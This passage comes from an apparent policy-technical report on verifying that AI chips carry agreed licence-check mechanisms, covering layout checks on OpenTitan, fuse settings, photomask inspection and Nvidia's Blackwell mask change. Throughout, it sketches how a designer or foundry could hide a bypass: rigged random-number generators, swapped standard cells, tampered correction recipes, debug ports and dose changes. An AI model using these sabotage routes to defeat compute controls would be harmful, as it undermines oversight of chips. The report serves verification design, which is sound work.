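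The nuclear precedents also mostly involve checking places and quantities, whereas inspecting a chip design could let a competitor copy it. A closer parallel is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. It relied on equipment that let American inspectors confirm that missiles leaving a particular Soviet factory complied. Harack and colleagues stress that work on such methods began years before the signing, partly because the methods had to protect secrets. An equivalent for masks might compare the mask data with the approved layout and reveal only whether the two matched. Ilhan and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which neutral third parties verify compliance and companies share data in ways that protect their secrets.

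Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms, as Harack and colleagues note. A chip designer could show inspectors a layout file in the same way, without admitting anyone to a factory. This might be acceptable sooner than a mask inspection, but inspectors would see only the file and would need other evidence of which masks the foundry used.

The flexHEG proposal is meant to leave fewer secrets to protect. If the guarantee processor's design is public, its designer has little to hide. Aarne and Petrie would also publish the oversight procedures, because they think the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway. The factory's manufacturing methods would still be exposed to cameras and resident overseers, which is another reason to prefer an older process that more companies have mastered.

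Nuclear history also suggests that inspectors can gain wider access after a failure. Early safeguards focused on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and Baker argues that this shock led governments to accept much stronger checks. Similarly, if an AI agreement covered only declared masks, a factory could pass every inspection and still print chips from an undeclared set.

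## Checking submitted design data, with OpenTitan as the example

Before inspectors check masks, they need a layout file that they know contains the agreed circuit. No circuit has been agreed for AI chips yet, so a security chip called OpenTitan is a useful stand-in, because anyone can read its logic description and a commercial manufacturer now produces it. OpenTitan is a root of trust, a small processor that holds secret keys and checks that a device starts only authorised software. A licence check or location check would need many of the same parts, including key storage, cryptographic circuits and a source of random numbers. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan as a possible basis for flexHEG, along with Caliptra, a root of trust that companies can build into larger data-centre chips.

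### How OpenTitan reached silicon

Google and several partners started OpenTitan in 2018, and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, maintains it. In June 2023 the developers froze the logic description of the first chip, Earl Grey, and released it for synthesis, layout and fabrication. According to Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023), the project then had more than 1.5 million lines of code, including 500,000 lines describing hardware. The developers ran over 40,000 tests a night, which covered more than 90 per cent of the code and of the functions they had listed. That is thorough by industry standards, but a test can run a line of code without showing that it is correct for every input.

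Tape-out followed in mid-2023 and engineering samples in 2024, according to Electronic Design's *Open for Business*. The chip company Nuvoton had begun making the production version by February 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale by March 2026, and Google expected the chip to be in its data centres later that year (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026).

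In *Announcing OpenTitan, the First Transparent Silicon Root of Trust*, lowRISC promised openness only up to the "foundry boundary". Companies that build the chip still need proprietary memory blocks and power circuits from a foundry, as well as analogue circuits and some vendor software, as lowRISC's *OpenTitan* explains. One of the closed analogue blocks generates the clocks, the core power supplies and the raw random bits, and contains the sensors that detect physical tampering. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes this block's connections and behaviour, but its internal design is not public.

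The final layout is closed too. *ZTEE*, an essay from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, gives the usual reason, which is that a layout contains standard cells that the foundry supplies under a confidentiality agreement. A designer therefore can't publish the layout even if it owns everything else. A few foundries have made the cells for old processes public, but the most advanced of these was at 130 nanometres when Flashbots wrote the essay. Making a chip at 130 nanometres can cost 20 times as much as at 28 nanometres.

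Anyone can therefore review OpenTitan's logic, but checking that the layout implements it requires the manufacturer's cooperation. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German laboratory Fraunhofer AISEC, describes independent tests of finished chips, both engineering and production versions. The laboratory attacked the chips with lasers and measured their emissions to see whether an attacker could extract keys or disrupt the chip's checks. These tests provide evidence about how well the design resists attack, but they do not establish that the layout matches the public code.

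### From shapes back to the agreed design

An inspector with full access would first choose an exact version of OpenTitan as the reference, because the public code keeps changing. The inspector would use Earl Grey release 1.0.0, which OpenTitan identifies as its first production silicon.

The next step, netlist extraction, recovers the circuit from the layout. Software records a transistor wherever a gate shape crosses a strip of active silicon, then traces the wiring. Shapes that touch on the same metal layer form one conductor, and small connecting shapes join conductors on different layers. KLayout's *Layout vs. Schematic (LVS) Overview*, the manual for a free layout program, notes that extraction uses only the shapes. Names and labels make debugging easier, but extraction doesn't depend on them, so a designer can't make a missing circuit appear by labelling an empty area "licence check".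 The inspector does need the foundry's rules on which combinations of layers form a transistor or a connection. A dishonest foundry could supply false rules, so it would be sensible to test them first on small layouts with known circuits.

Layout-versus-schematic (LVS) software then compares the extracted netlist with a reference netlist, normally the one from which the designer produced the layout. It pairs up transistors and wires until everything in one netlist has a counterpart in the other, or reports where the pairing fails. A complete match proves that the shapes form the circuit in the reference netlist, but not that this circuit does what the agreement requires.

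An LVS match can also leave parts of the layout unchecked. The software can treat a large block, such as a memory, as a "black box" and check only the connections at its edge. Engineers do this to save time when somebody has already verified the block separately. An inspector who accepts a match without asking for the list of black boxes may approve a layout with circuits that LVS did not check.

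Equivalence checking tests whether the reference netlist computes the same function as the public code. In the method described in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018), both versions of the design receive the same inputs, and an exclusive-or gate compares each pair of outputs, producing a 1 only if they differ. An or gate combines the results into a single bit, and a program called a SAT solver searches for any input that would make this bit 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two versions compute the same function. Chips also store information from one clock tick to the next, so the tools usually match up the memory elements in both versions and compare the logic between those elements piece by piece.

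This is much stronger than testing. Suppose somebody adds a circuit that switches off the licence check when a particular 64-bit number appears. Flashbots estimates that recognising that number takes little more than 100 logic gates. Testing every possible number at a billion a second would take about 585 years, but a solver can find the right one by working backwards through the logic.

The proof holds only under the assumptions the engineers gave the tool. They normally set the scan chains as inactive, because the public code may not contain them. The result then covers normal operation but not test mode, so an inspector should read the list of assumptions as carefully as the result. OpenTitan may need another exception. Its logic contains a fixed secret unlocking value that is the same for every chip. The manufacturer would have good reason to substitute its own value in its private copy.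 If it does, the netlist will differ from the public code at that point, and the inspector will have to decide whether the difference is harmless.

The standard cells need checking as well, because an equivalence checker takes each cell's function from the foundry's library and doesn't look at the transistors inside. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) found that current cell libraries give an attacker many opportunities to swap one cell for another in ways that are very hard to see in images of a chip. Extracting the circuit from a complete layout file, down to the transistors, should expose a swap, because a cell with a different function has different transistors or connections. An inspector who received only the outlines of the cells couldn't do this check.

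Once every comparison has succeeded, the layout becomes the approved layout and the inspector records its hash. The hash adds no evidence about the circuit, because it would match even if the inspectors had made a mistake. Recording hashes of the public code, the foundry's rules and the list of assumptions too would help a second team repeat the work. Industry is moving toward similar records for its own reasons. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports a proposal by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD to use signatures and hashes to link design files, manufacturing records and finished chips, with outside auditors reviewing the evidence.

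### Blocks and shapes that arrive later

A hash is useful only if inspectors take it at the right moment, because the file a designer submits may not be the one the foundry uses to make masks.

Memory blocks are one reason, because a chip's layout may contain only their outlines until near the end. Some designers receive the full blocks. CERN's *Integration of non-OA IP blocks into a Digital-on-Top design flow* (2026), a guide for the physics laboratory's own chip designers, describes foundry memories that come with their own layout files. Tech Design Forum's *A better way to merge design files for physical verification* describes a single command that replaces the outlines across a whole chip, sometimes thousands of them, with the full blocks. If the designer runs that command before submission, the inspector can check the complete file. If the foundry holds the inner detail and merges it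 after submission, the submitted file's hash will not match the merged file's, even when both parties are honest.

Filler shapes cause a similar problem. Factories polish each layer flat, and the polishing is even only if metal covers a similar share of every region. Software therefore adds many small, unconnected pieces of metal to the emptier areas, sometimes after submission. Foundries may also adjust the designer's own shapes. *Fab Forensics*, by Bloom, Narahari and Simha, gives the example of widening a line that the factory's machines can't print reliably.

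A hash comparison alone can't distinguish a harmless piece of filler from a wire that bypasses the licence check. The inspector can tell them apart by overlaying the two layouts, listing every area that only one layout covers, and extracting the netlist again. If the only differences are unconnected filler, the circuit is unchanged. It is simplest to wait until all the blocks and filler are in place, repeat the checks, and then hash the result. Mask data preparation then changes the shapes again, and checking those changes requires a different comparison.

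Bloom and colleagues propose keeping a record instead. A security chip in the foundry's editing computer would hash the submitted layout, add each later edit to the calculation along with who made it and when, and sign the result. The designer could then repeat the calculation, and the foundry could print the final hash in an unused corner of the chip. They assume that the foundry's owner is honest and only individual employees might cheat. Under an international agreement, the owner or its government may be the main suspect, so inspectors would need control of the computer that keeps the log. Inspectors would still have to examine the edits, because a signature doesn't show that an edit is harmless.

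These checks require access to files that designers and foundries guard closely. Flashbots suggests letting a small group of verifiers see the layout and the foundry's data, then state publicly whether both match the netlist. Outsiders would have less reason to believe the group if the foundry chose its members. States could appoint their own members or use cryptographic proofs that reveal only the result. However, Flashbots expects such proofs to take a lot of computation for comparisons this complex.

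### Present, connected and impossible to bypass

A successful comparison with OpenTitan's code would be evidence that the agreed circuit is present. An agreement would also depend on the AI chip being unable to work without the circuit, and on nothing else in the chip defeating it.

Presence is the easiest to show because the inspector has an exact reference. Synthesis software can blur the boundary between a block and the logic around it, but the designer can tell the software to keep the boundary intact. The closed blocks are a more serious obstacle. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which each licence-checking block generates a random 128-bit number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. Even after regulators have issued trillions of licences, the chance of a repeat is negligible. But if somebody rigged the random number generator to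 produce only four billion different numbers, the old licences would cover practically all of them, and anyone who had collected those licences could run the chips without permission. The digital circuit would still pass an equivalence check. To show that the mechanism is present in any useful sense, the inspector would have to examine the generator as well, and Petrie acknowledges that such generators are hard to verify.

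An inspector could check the connection with a method from OpenTitan's own testing. Developers list the connections that must exist between blocks, and a formal tool checks each one exhaustively, as Open Se Cura's *Formal Verification Setup* describes. The inspector's list would contain the wires that should run from the licence circuit to the arithmetic units. However, a wire between them doesn't guarantee that the licence circuit controls the units. The wire might lead to an OR gate whose other input is permanently on, and then the units would run whatever the licence circuit did.

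The inspector therefore has to prove that the logic controlled by each of Petrie's blocks does nothing whenever that block's allowance is zero. The allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each operation. A formal tool may be able to prove this for one small block. It is harder to be sure that the blocks control every route a useful calculation could take. Petrie warns that users might rewrite their software to run only on parts of the chip that no block controls, and recommends auditing the layout to make sure several blocks guard every path. If the inspector's list leaves out one group of arithmetic units, that group will run without a licence even if every proof succeeds.

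This is harder than showing presence because the public design doesn't provide the answer. The inspector has to understand the proprietary AI chip well enough to know what a complete list would contain. OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a separate chip, and the wires between it and a processor are in the package or on the circuit board, so a layout can't establish whether the processor depends on it. Another version, Darjeeling, is meant to be built into a larger chip, whose layout would show the connections.

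The last claim is that nothing defeats the mechanism. A debugging port might let someone write a large number into the allowance. A test signal might reset the licence circuit to a state in which it approves everything. Thousands of separate licence blocks offer little protection here, because a designer could disable them all with one test signal. Although the blocks are tiny, the bypass could be anywhere on the chip.

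Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, separates trust that a chip's design is what its maker claims from trust that the factory followed the design. Equivalence checking does not establish the first kind of trust. If the designer's own logic description contains a bypass, the netlist and layout will contain it too, and every comparison between them will succeed. Somebody has to read the description and recognise the bypass. OpenTitan, which is far simpler than an AI processor, has half a million lines of hardware code.

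Inspectors could reduce the work by tracing every wire that enters the licence circuit and proving that only a valid licence can raise the allowance. That would rule out the debugging port in the example, but not a circuit that briefly lowered the supply voltage to make a check fail, because the proof assumes that the gates work normally. The review would therefore have to extend to the power supply, clocks, reset signals and test circuits, which run through the whole chip.

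Even a public design can contain a weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. They recommend an international review in which the designers justify every choice, and think this would work better for logic than for physical defences such as tamper-proof enclosures. Such a review seems feasible for a small mechanism. Reviewing the AI chip around it in the same way would require the owner to explain its most valuable trade secrets to foreign reviewers, so inspectors might have to settle for reviewing the parts that can reach the mechanism.

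### Settings that are not in the layout

Two chips made from the same approved layout can behave very differently once the manufacturer has set their fuses. OpenTitan stores its operating state in such fuses, which are a form of one-time-programmable memory. The main states in OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* are as follows.

| State | Debugging | Factory test functions | Next states, apart from scrapping |
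|---|---|---|---|
| Test unlocked | On | On | Test locked, development, production, production end or repair |
| Development | On | Off | Repair, with a secret token |
| Production | Off | Off | Repair, with a secret token |
| Production end | Off | Off | None |
| Repair | On | On | None |

The layout shows that all five states exist but can't show which one a chip is in. A factory could ship some chips in the development state, with debugging on, without changing any masks. It could also ship them in the production state and reopen them later, since the company that made the chip controls the repair token. An agreement could require the "production end" state, which prevents reopening but also means the maker can't fully investigate a faulty chip.

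OpenTitan has some protection against secret reopening. The hardware erases the owner's stored software before a chip enters the repair state, and it derives different keys in each state. A chip in repair could not sign messages with its production keys, so an inspector who had recorded its production identity should be able to detect the change. The designers also decided against a temporary way to unlock debugging in production chips, because it could let an outsider take control without the processor detecting it. Caliptra does include a debug-unlocked production state, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. The parties to an agreement based on Caliptra would have to decide who could unlock debugging.

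Fuses also determine which software the chip trusts. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes storage for eight code-signing keys, each of which can be blank, enabled or disabled. An inspector can find this storage in the layout, but the keys are added later. Petrie prefers to put licensing keys in mask ROM. Inspectors can check those keys because they are part of the layout, but a new key requires a new mask. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals one. Combining the two ideas would give each batch its own version of at least one mask, and inspectors would have to approve every version.

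The tamper sensors also depend on settings. Nuvoton controls most of the protections in the analogue block through stored values, which the chip's start-up code copies from one-time memory. Other stored values set that code's response to a sensor alarm, which can range from halting immediately to ignoring it. A layout could therefore contain every sensor in the agreed design while the finished chip ignored them.

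A bad firmware update later on could remove the restriction altogether if the firmware decides whether a licence is valid, but may only stop the chip from working if the licence check relies on firmware just to deliver licences. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features under licence after purchase, as a commercial precedent for licensing AI chips.

Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and other steps before delivery. One of them could leave out a separate security chip. One could also generate a chip's secret key on an outside computer, load it into the fuses and keep a copy to answer location checks in the chip's place. Checking the approved layout or examining the chip would not reveal the copy.

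## Checking masks against the design data

An approved layout defines what a chip's masks should print, but an inspector still has to check that they do. Comparing the masks directly with the layout would show billions of differences even if everyone had been honest, because mask data preparation alters almost every shape on the finest layers. Mask shops already compare masks with a data file to find defects, and an inspector could use much of that work, but the file comes from the companies being inspected.

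### The mask set for Nvidia's Blackwell

TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell on a version of its 4-nanometre process, which TSMC describes as an enhancement of its 5-nanometre process. Neither company publishes the number of masks in the set, but in 2019 TSMC showed a chart of relative mask counts for several processes, and outsiders have used it to estimate the actual counts. SemiWiki estimated 70 masks for the 5-nanometre process, about 15 of them for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* gives 75 to 80, apparently because it started from a higher count for an older process.

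EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 in older scanners, so it can print finer detail in one exposure. AnandTech estimated that the 5-nanometre process would have needed more than 110 masks without EUV. TSMC's first 3-nanometre process has up to 25 EUV layers, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*. The main version that followed has 19 or 20, according to Silicon Matter's *ASML debunks peak litho narrative*. It also splits fewer layers across two EUV masks, according to Byrne's *N3E Will Be TSMC’s Main 3nm Node*.

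Public estimates of what a mask set costs are getting old. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* put the cost at more than $10 million for a 7-nanometre process and projected about $40 million at 3 nanometres. The cost of Blackwell's mask set is presumably between the two.

In the year to June 2020, mask makers took an average of about 12 hours to write a mask with a multi-beam writer, a machine that draws with many electron beams at once. At that rate, a single machine would need five weeks to write 70 masks, although mask shops have several machines and write simpler masks faster. The files are also very large. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, a 2026 discussion among mask specialists, Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask software company D2S, spoke of handling 5-terabyte files.

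### One wire, from layout to mask

Take a wire 14 nanometres wide and 140 nanometres long, on one of the chip's finest metal layers. SemiWiki estimates that wires on such a layer repeat every 28 nanometres, which leaves 14 for the wire and 14 for the gap. In the layout file, the wire is a rectangle with four corners. (The sizes of the corrections below are invented, but they show the kind of change the software makes.)

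The software first has to determine which mask the wire goes on. One EUV mask may be able to carry all the wires on the layer, but with 193-nanometre light, the wires are too close together for a single exposure. Dick James, writing in Semiconductor Digest about a similar layer, listed three separate exposures or self-aligned quadruple patterning as alternatives. Either would also need a couple of masks to cut the lines to length. In quadruple patterning, the factory prints coarse lines, coats their sides with thin films and uses the films as a pattern for finer lines, then repeats the process. The finished wire may therefore not appear on any mask. An inspector would have to work out its position from the coarse lines, the thickness of the films and the cuts.

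Suppose the layer has one EUV mask. Light blurs small shapes, so a simulation predicts that a wire drawn as a plain rectangle would print with rounded ends and come out 16 nanometres short. A vertical connection at one end might then miss it. Optical proximity correction (OPC) changes the mask shape to compensate. The software lengthens the wire by 9 nanometres at each end and widens the last 12 nanometres of each end from 14 to 18 nanometres. It simulates the result and keeps adjusting until the predicted wire is within, say, 1 nanometre of the layout.

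If there is empty space beside the wire, the software may add a thin bar on each side. These bars, called assist features, are too narrow to print, but they help the wire print consistently when the focus drifts slightly. The scanner shrinks the pattern by a factor of four, so the shapes on the mask are four times their size on the wafer. On the mask, the wire is now a dumbbell shape 632 nanometres long, 56 wide in the middle and 72 wide at the ends, with a bar on either side that isn't in the layout.

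Inverse lithography goes further by starting from the desired shape on the wafer and computing the mask most likely to produce it, both under ideal conditions and when manufacturing varies a little (*Curvilinear masks overview*, 2024). The result is naturally curved, so the dumbbell would look more like a bone. Older mask writers worked in rectangles, so software had to convert the curves into right-angled steps, but multi-beam writers can draw the curves directly.

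Curved masks are still the exception. Glen Scheid, who manages mask operations at the memory maker Micron, told Semiconductor Engineering that manufacturers use them for particularly complex areas. In an eBeam Initiative survey of industry specialists (2025), 77 per cent expected leading mask shops to be able to handle at least a limited number of curved masks in volume production by the end of 2026.

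The last step is fracturing, which turns the shapes into commands for the mask writer. A writer that exposes one rectangle at a time needs three for the dumbbell and two for the bars, so one rectangle in the layout has become five. Software has traditionally replaced curves with many short straight lines. This makes the file larger and can shift the edges slightly, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A New Fracture Engine For Curvilinear Masks And MULTIGON Mask Data*, an article promoting Synopsys software. A newer format, MULTIGON, stores the curves themselves. Two files can therefore have completely different hashes even though they describe practically the same mask.

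### How mask shops find errors

There are two common ways to inspect a mask. If the mask carries several copies of a die, the inspection machine can compare them with each other. This isn't possible for Blackwell, because each of its two large dies nearly fills the printable area, leaving room for only one copy. The other way is die-to-database inspection, in which a computer predicts the machine's image from the mask data and compares it with the real one. Lasertec's EUV inspection machines can do both, as *Actinic pattern mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography* describes.

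Engineers review the differences, repair the ones that matter and inspect the mask again. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, told Semiconductor Engineering that this cycle remains the biggest technical bottleneck in mask making. *Source performance metrics for EUV mask inspection* (Juschkin, Wack and Westphal, 2020), a presentation from the equipment maker KLA, shows further inspections after the mask shop fits a protective membrane called a pellicle, when the mask arrives at the chip factory, and periodically during use.

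KLA's Teron machines inspect masks with 193-nanometre light, while Lasertec's ACTIS machines use the same 13.5-nanometre light as an EUV scanner. The shorter wavelength gives 4.7 times the resolution, according to *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography* (2024). Unlike 193-nanometre light, it can also pass through an EUV pellicle, so an inspector can recheck a mask at the factory without removing this cover. According to Todoroki and Miyai's *Actinic patterned mask inspection for EUV lithography* (2023), 193-nanometre inspection also misses phase defects, which alter the timing of the reflected light waves. KLA also sells electron-beam machines, which offer even finer resolution but have traditionally been slow.

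In a 2023 survey reported by Semiconductor Digest, specialists expected the share of EUV masks inspected with EUV light to rise from 30 per cent that year to 63 per cent in 2026. Lasertec (2025) has since introduced a machine for chip factories that is three times as fast as its 2019 model.

Juschkin and colleagues give a rule of thumb for lines about 16 nanometres wide on the wafer. An unwanted speck on the mask changes the width of the printed line by a fraction roughly equal to the speck's area in square nanometres divided by 4,000. A 10 per cent change therefore corresponds to a speck of 400 square nanometres, or 20 nanometres across, and inspection machines have to find errors of about this size. The example wire covers more than 31,000 square nanometres on the mask, nearly 80 times as much, so adding or removing a whole wire would be far above the threshold.

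Sabotage that slightly thins a wire so that it wears out early would be much closer to the detection limit. That limit also has to keep shrinking. For high-NA scanners, the next generation of EUV machines, specialists worry about mask errors smaller than 15 nanometres. Levinson explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Curvilinear Masks Push The Limits Of Inspection And Metrology* that small defects stand out less because finer EUV images need light that strikes the mask at steeper angles, where the mask reflects less of it.

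Juschkin and colleagues assumed five hours for one EUV inspection, during which the machine would have to capture at least 20 to 30 trillion pixels. If all of Blackwell's masks took that long, one machine would need about 15 days to inspect them all once. Newer machines should be faster, and the coarser masks should take less time.

### What an inspector would need besides a defect scan

A defect scan checks whether a mask matches the mask data. If someone had added a bypass to those data, a perfect mask would contain it and pass the scan. Bloom and colleagues likewise note that mask inspection isn't designed to find changes introduced at a foundry's editing computers.

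The inspectors therefore need a reference that the mask shop can't alter. The obvious choice is the approved layout, kept under their control since they accepted it. The foundry's software converts this layout into mask data, so the inspectors must either trust that software or check its output without relying on it. OPC software changes billions of shapes, too many to review by eye. Its behaviour depends on the foundry's "recipe", a long set of instructions and process models. A dishonest foundry could write a recipe that detects one pattern in the licence circuit and secretly adds a connection there.

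AI makes this software harder to audit. At a panel alongside a lithography symposium in February 2026, specialists from companies including Samsung, Intel and IBM agreed that AI was increasingly necessary for preparing advanced masks. They also asked how they could verify its output (Gianfagna, 2026, *Synopsys Explores AI/ML Impact on Mask Synthesis at SPIE 2026*).

Inspection machines also use AI. *Actinic patterned mask die-to-database inspection for High-NA EUV lithography* (Todoroki, Hanamoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lasertec machine that uses machine learning to generate the expected image of a mask, which reduces false alarms from rough edges. But if a mask shop trained such a model on its own masks, the model might learn to treat an unauthorised shape as normal.

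The machine's operator could deceive an inspector in simpler ways, by excluding a small area from the scan or playing back stored images of an unaltered mask. The inspector could test for this by bringing a mask with secret alterations and checking whether the machine finds them all. The inspector could also photograph a few randomly chosen places on the real mask with a separate electron microscope and compare the pictures with the machine's images. Buying the machine from an established supplier might not reassure China, since KLA is American and Lasertec is Japanese.

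Mask shops would object to repeated extra scans because they cause delays and because an EUV light source can shed particles onto the mask. Using the cleanest results from scanners, Juschkin and colleagues estimated that an inspection machine with a similar source would drop at least one particle on a mask about every 15 inspections. They also aimed to keep the change in the mask's reflectivity below 0.1 per cent over 25 inspections. The inspector would do better to observe a scan that the shop already needs to do and take a signed copy of the images.

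The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a match. Fujimura gave the example of a square corner that comes out rounded by 12 nanometres in one place and 14 in another, which makes it hard to tell normal variation from an error. Specifying a curve that the mask writer can produce avoids some false alarms. But Germain Fenger of Synopsys said that mask shops don't yet agree on how to qualify curved masks. Two honest shops could give different verdicts on the same mask, so a treaty would need to set its own tolerance.

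### Recompute the corrections, or simulate the print?

An inspector can check the mask data by repeating the foundry's work. The inspector runs the same version of the OPC software on the approved layout, with the same recipe, and compares the result with the mask data. If the two match everywhere, the mask data contain only what the recipe produces from the approved layout.

This test is strict but awkward in practice. The recipe contains some of the foundry's most valuable secrets, including detailed models of its process. The test also requires the same company's software, because another company's would produce different shapes that might print equally well. Even the same software may give slightly different results on different computers. Foundries don't always run the whole job from the beginning, either. Fenger said the industry is looking at storing earlier results and recomputing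 only what has changed. Scheid raised the problem of fixing an error found after OPC without running the whole correction again. If engineers make such a fix by hand, a fresh calculation won't reproduce it, and they will have to explain the difference.

The larger weakness is that the recipe could be written to add an unauthorised connection. If the inspector runs the same recipe, its output will contain that connection too, and the comparison will show a match.

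Simulation starts from the mask data instead. The inspector calculates how light from the mask would expose the wafer, predicts the printed shapes and compares them with the approved layout. The inspector doesn't need to know which software designed the mask shapes, or why. In the example, the dumbbell should print as a wire about 14 nanometres wide and 140 long, and the two bars should not print.

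The tolerance can be fairly generous. If the inspector accepts edges up to 3 nanometres out of place, ordinary variation should usually pass. An unauthorised link between two neighbouring wires has to cross a 14-nanometre gap, and a break has to remove the full 14-nanometre width of a wire, so both should fail. The inspector can then extract the circuit from the predicted shapes, as from a layout, to confirm that the connections match the design.

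Engineers already do something similar when they review masks. They typically imitate the scanner and compare the resulting image with the target for the wafer, according to Fenger in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*. The industry still struggles to predict which tiny defects will affect the finished wafer. The inspector's task is easier, because detecting a missing wire doesn't require a model accurate to a fraction of a nanometre.

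Simulation needs some of the foundry's information too, such as the shape of the scanner's light source and how the light-sensitive coating responds. A rough model might be enough, and inspectors could build one themselves and check it by having the foundry print a test pattern while they watched. For layers that use several ordinary exposures, they would simulate each mask and combine the results. With quadruple patterning, they would also have to model the films and the etching, so the foundry would have to reveal more of its process.

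In principle, an attacker could make an assist feature just narrow enough not to print at the declared exposure dose, then print it by using a different dose. The inspector should therefore simulate a range of doses and focus positions, and question any feature that prints near the edge of the range. Such a feature would look odd, because honest designers want assist features not to print even when the settings drift.

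Simulation is the better basis for an agreement between states that don't trust each other's software, because it tests what the mask will do and each state can write its own program. Recomputing is still useful as a second check on a few randomly chosen squares. Most corrections depend on nearby shapes, so the inspector wouldn't need to process the whole chip. The foundry could run the recipe under supervision without handing it over.

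Neither calculation checks the physical plate. The inspector still needs the die-to-database scan to compare the plate with the mask data, and the scan has to use exactly the same mask data file as the calculation.

### Settings that leave no trace on a mask

Masks determine where the factory treats the wafer, but not how much treatment those areas get. An implant mask, for instance, determines which transistors receive implanted atoms (doping), but the machine's operator sets the dose and energy.

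An attacker can force a transistor permanently on or off by giving it the wrong type of doping, which is very hard to see in ordinary images of a finished chip. But altering only certain transistors requires changing the implant mask, where the change appears as a plain shape of the kind that inspection machines find.

Changing only the dose does not alter the mask, but it cannot target individual transistors. SemiWiki reports that TSMC's 5-nanometre process supports seven threshold voltages, the voltages at which different types of transistor switch on. The masks determine each transistor's type, and the process settings determine the actual voltage for that type. Changing a setting would therefore affect every transistor of that type on the die, probably including thousands or millions that the chip needs in order to work.

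Two kinds of mechanism are more exposed. The first relies on a delicate balance between transistors, as a random number generator or a supply-voltage sensor may. A small shift could spoil that balance while the ordinary logic continued to work, so inspectors would need measurements from finished chips. The second uses a type of transistor that appears nowhere else on the chip, so an attacker could target that type. An agreement could rule this out by requiring the mechanism to share its transistor types with circuits the chip can't do without.

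Many other steps use no mask. The factory deposits films over the whole wafer, heats it, polishes it and etches away material for a set time. If an etch stops too early, the holes for some vertical connections may not open. This would normally damage the whole layer, and the chip would fail its tests. A small process change that only shortens the life of certain wires would be harder to notice. Inspecting a mask also can't reveal whether the factory used it, how many times it exposed the wafer through the mask, or at what dose.

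### Would it be enough to check the mechanism's own area?

Suppose the mechanism occupies 1 square millimetre of an 800-square-millimetre die. If scanning a full mask takes five hours, scanning that area would take about 23 seconds per mask, or less than half an hour for all 70 masks, excluding loading and alignment. The inspector would also see very little of Nvidia's design, which is probably the greater advantage.

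Such a check could show that the masks contain the mechanism, but it couldn't rule out a bypass elsewhere on the die. Extending the check to a border around the area would reveal the wires that enter and leave it, but not what happens to them farther away. If the licence blocks were scattered across the die, as in Ansari's design, there would be no separate area to check.

Checking random patches doesn't help much either. If an attacker has made one small change in the remaining area and inspectors check a tenth of that area, the inspectors have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing the change.

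Leaving whole layers out of the check is just as risky. Adding a wire requires changing only one metal mask, and removing a vertical connection may require changing only the mask for that connection's layer. The thick upper layers need checking too, even though they mostly carry power, because a missing connection there could cut power to the mechanism's sensors. These layers also have the largest shapes and the lightest corrections, so skipping them would save the inspector little work.

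The mask shop scans the full area anyway, so a partial check saves less than it seems to. Most of the inspector's extra work is obtaining a trustworthy reference and simulating the print, and computers can simulate the whole die. If secrecy is the obstacle, a supervised program could examine everything and show the inspector only the mechanism and any mismatches elsewhere, though both sides would still have to trust the computer.

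A separate guarantee chip would make a full check much easier. If it were made on a 28-nanometre process, it would need no EUV masks. Baas's *Photomasks* reports that Mark Papermaster, AMD's technology chief, put the cost of a 28-nanometre mask set at about $2 million in 2016. If the die measured 10 square millimetres, one mask could hold roughly 80 copies. Comparing the copies with each other would expose a change to one of them, but not the same change made to all 80, so the inspector would still have to check at least one against the approved layout.

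## Nvidia's Blackwell mask change and other revisions after approval

Designers often change a chip after its layout is approved, so the approved layout may no longer match the chip. Engineers call a limited change to a finished design an engineering change order (ECO). Most ECOs have an ordinary purpose, such as fixing a fault, and many replace only a few masks. Nvidia made such a change to Blackwell in 2024, while preparing to sell the chip in volume.

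### The change to Blackwell

According to Quartz, Jensen Huang had said that Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter of Nvidia's financial year, which ended on 28 July 2024. On 3 August, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) cited a report in The Information that design flaws had caused a delay.

Nvidia acknowledged the problem on 28 August, writing in a commentary on its results that it had "executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield", the share of dies that work. Customers had already received samples, but volume production would begin only in the quarter starting in late October, which Fortune (2024) noted was at the late end of the range Nvidia had given. According to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Huang told analysts that the new mask was complete. Quartz quoted him as also telling them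 that "there were no functional changes necessary". In October he said that a design flaw had lowered the yield of a chip that otherwise worked, and that it was "100% Nvidia's fault". TSMC had helped to fix it, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard.

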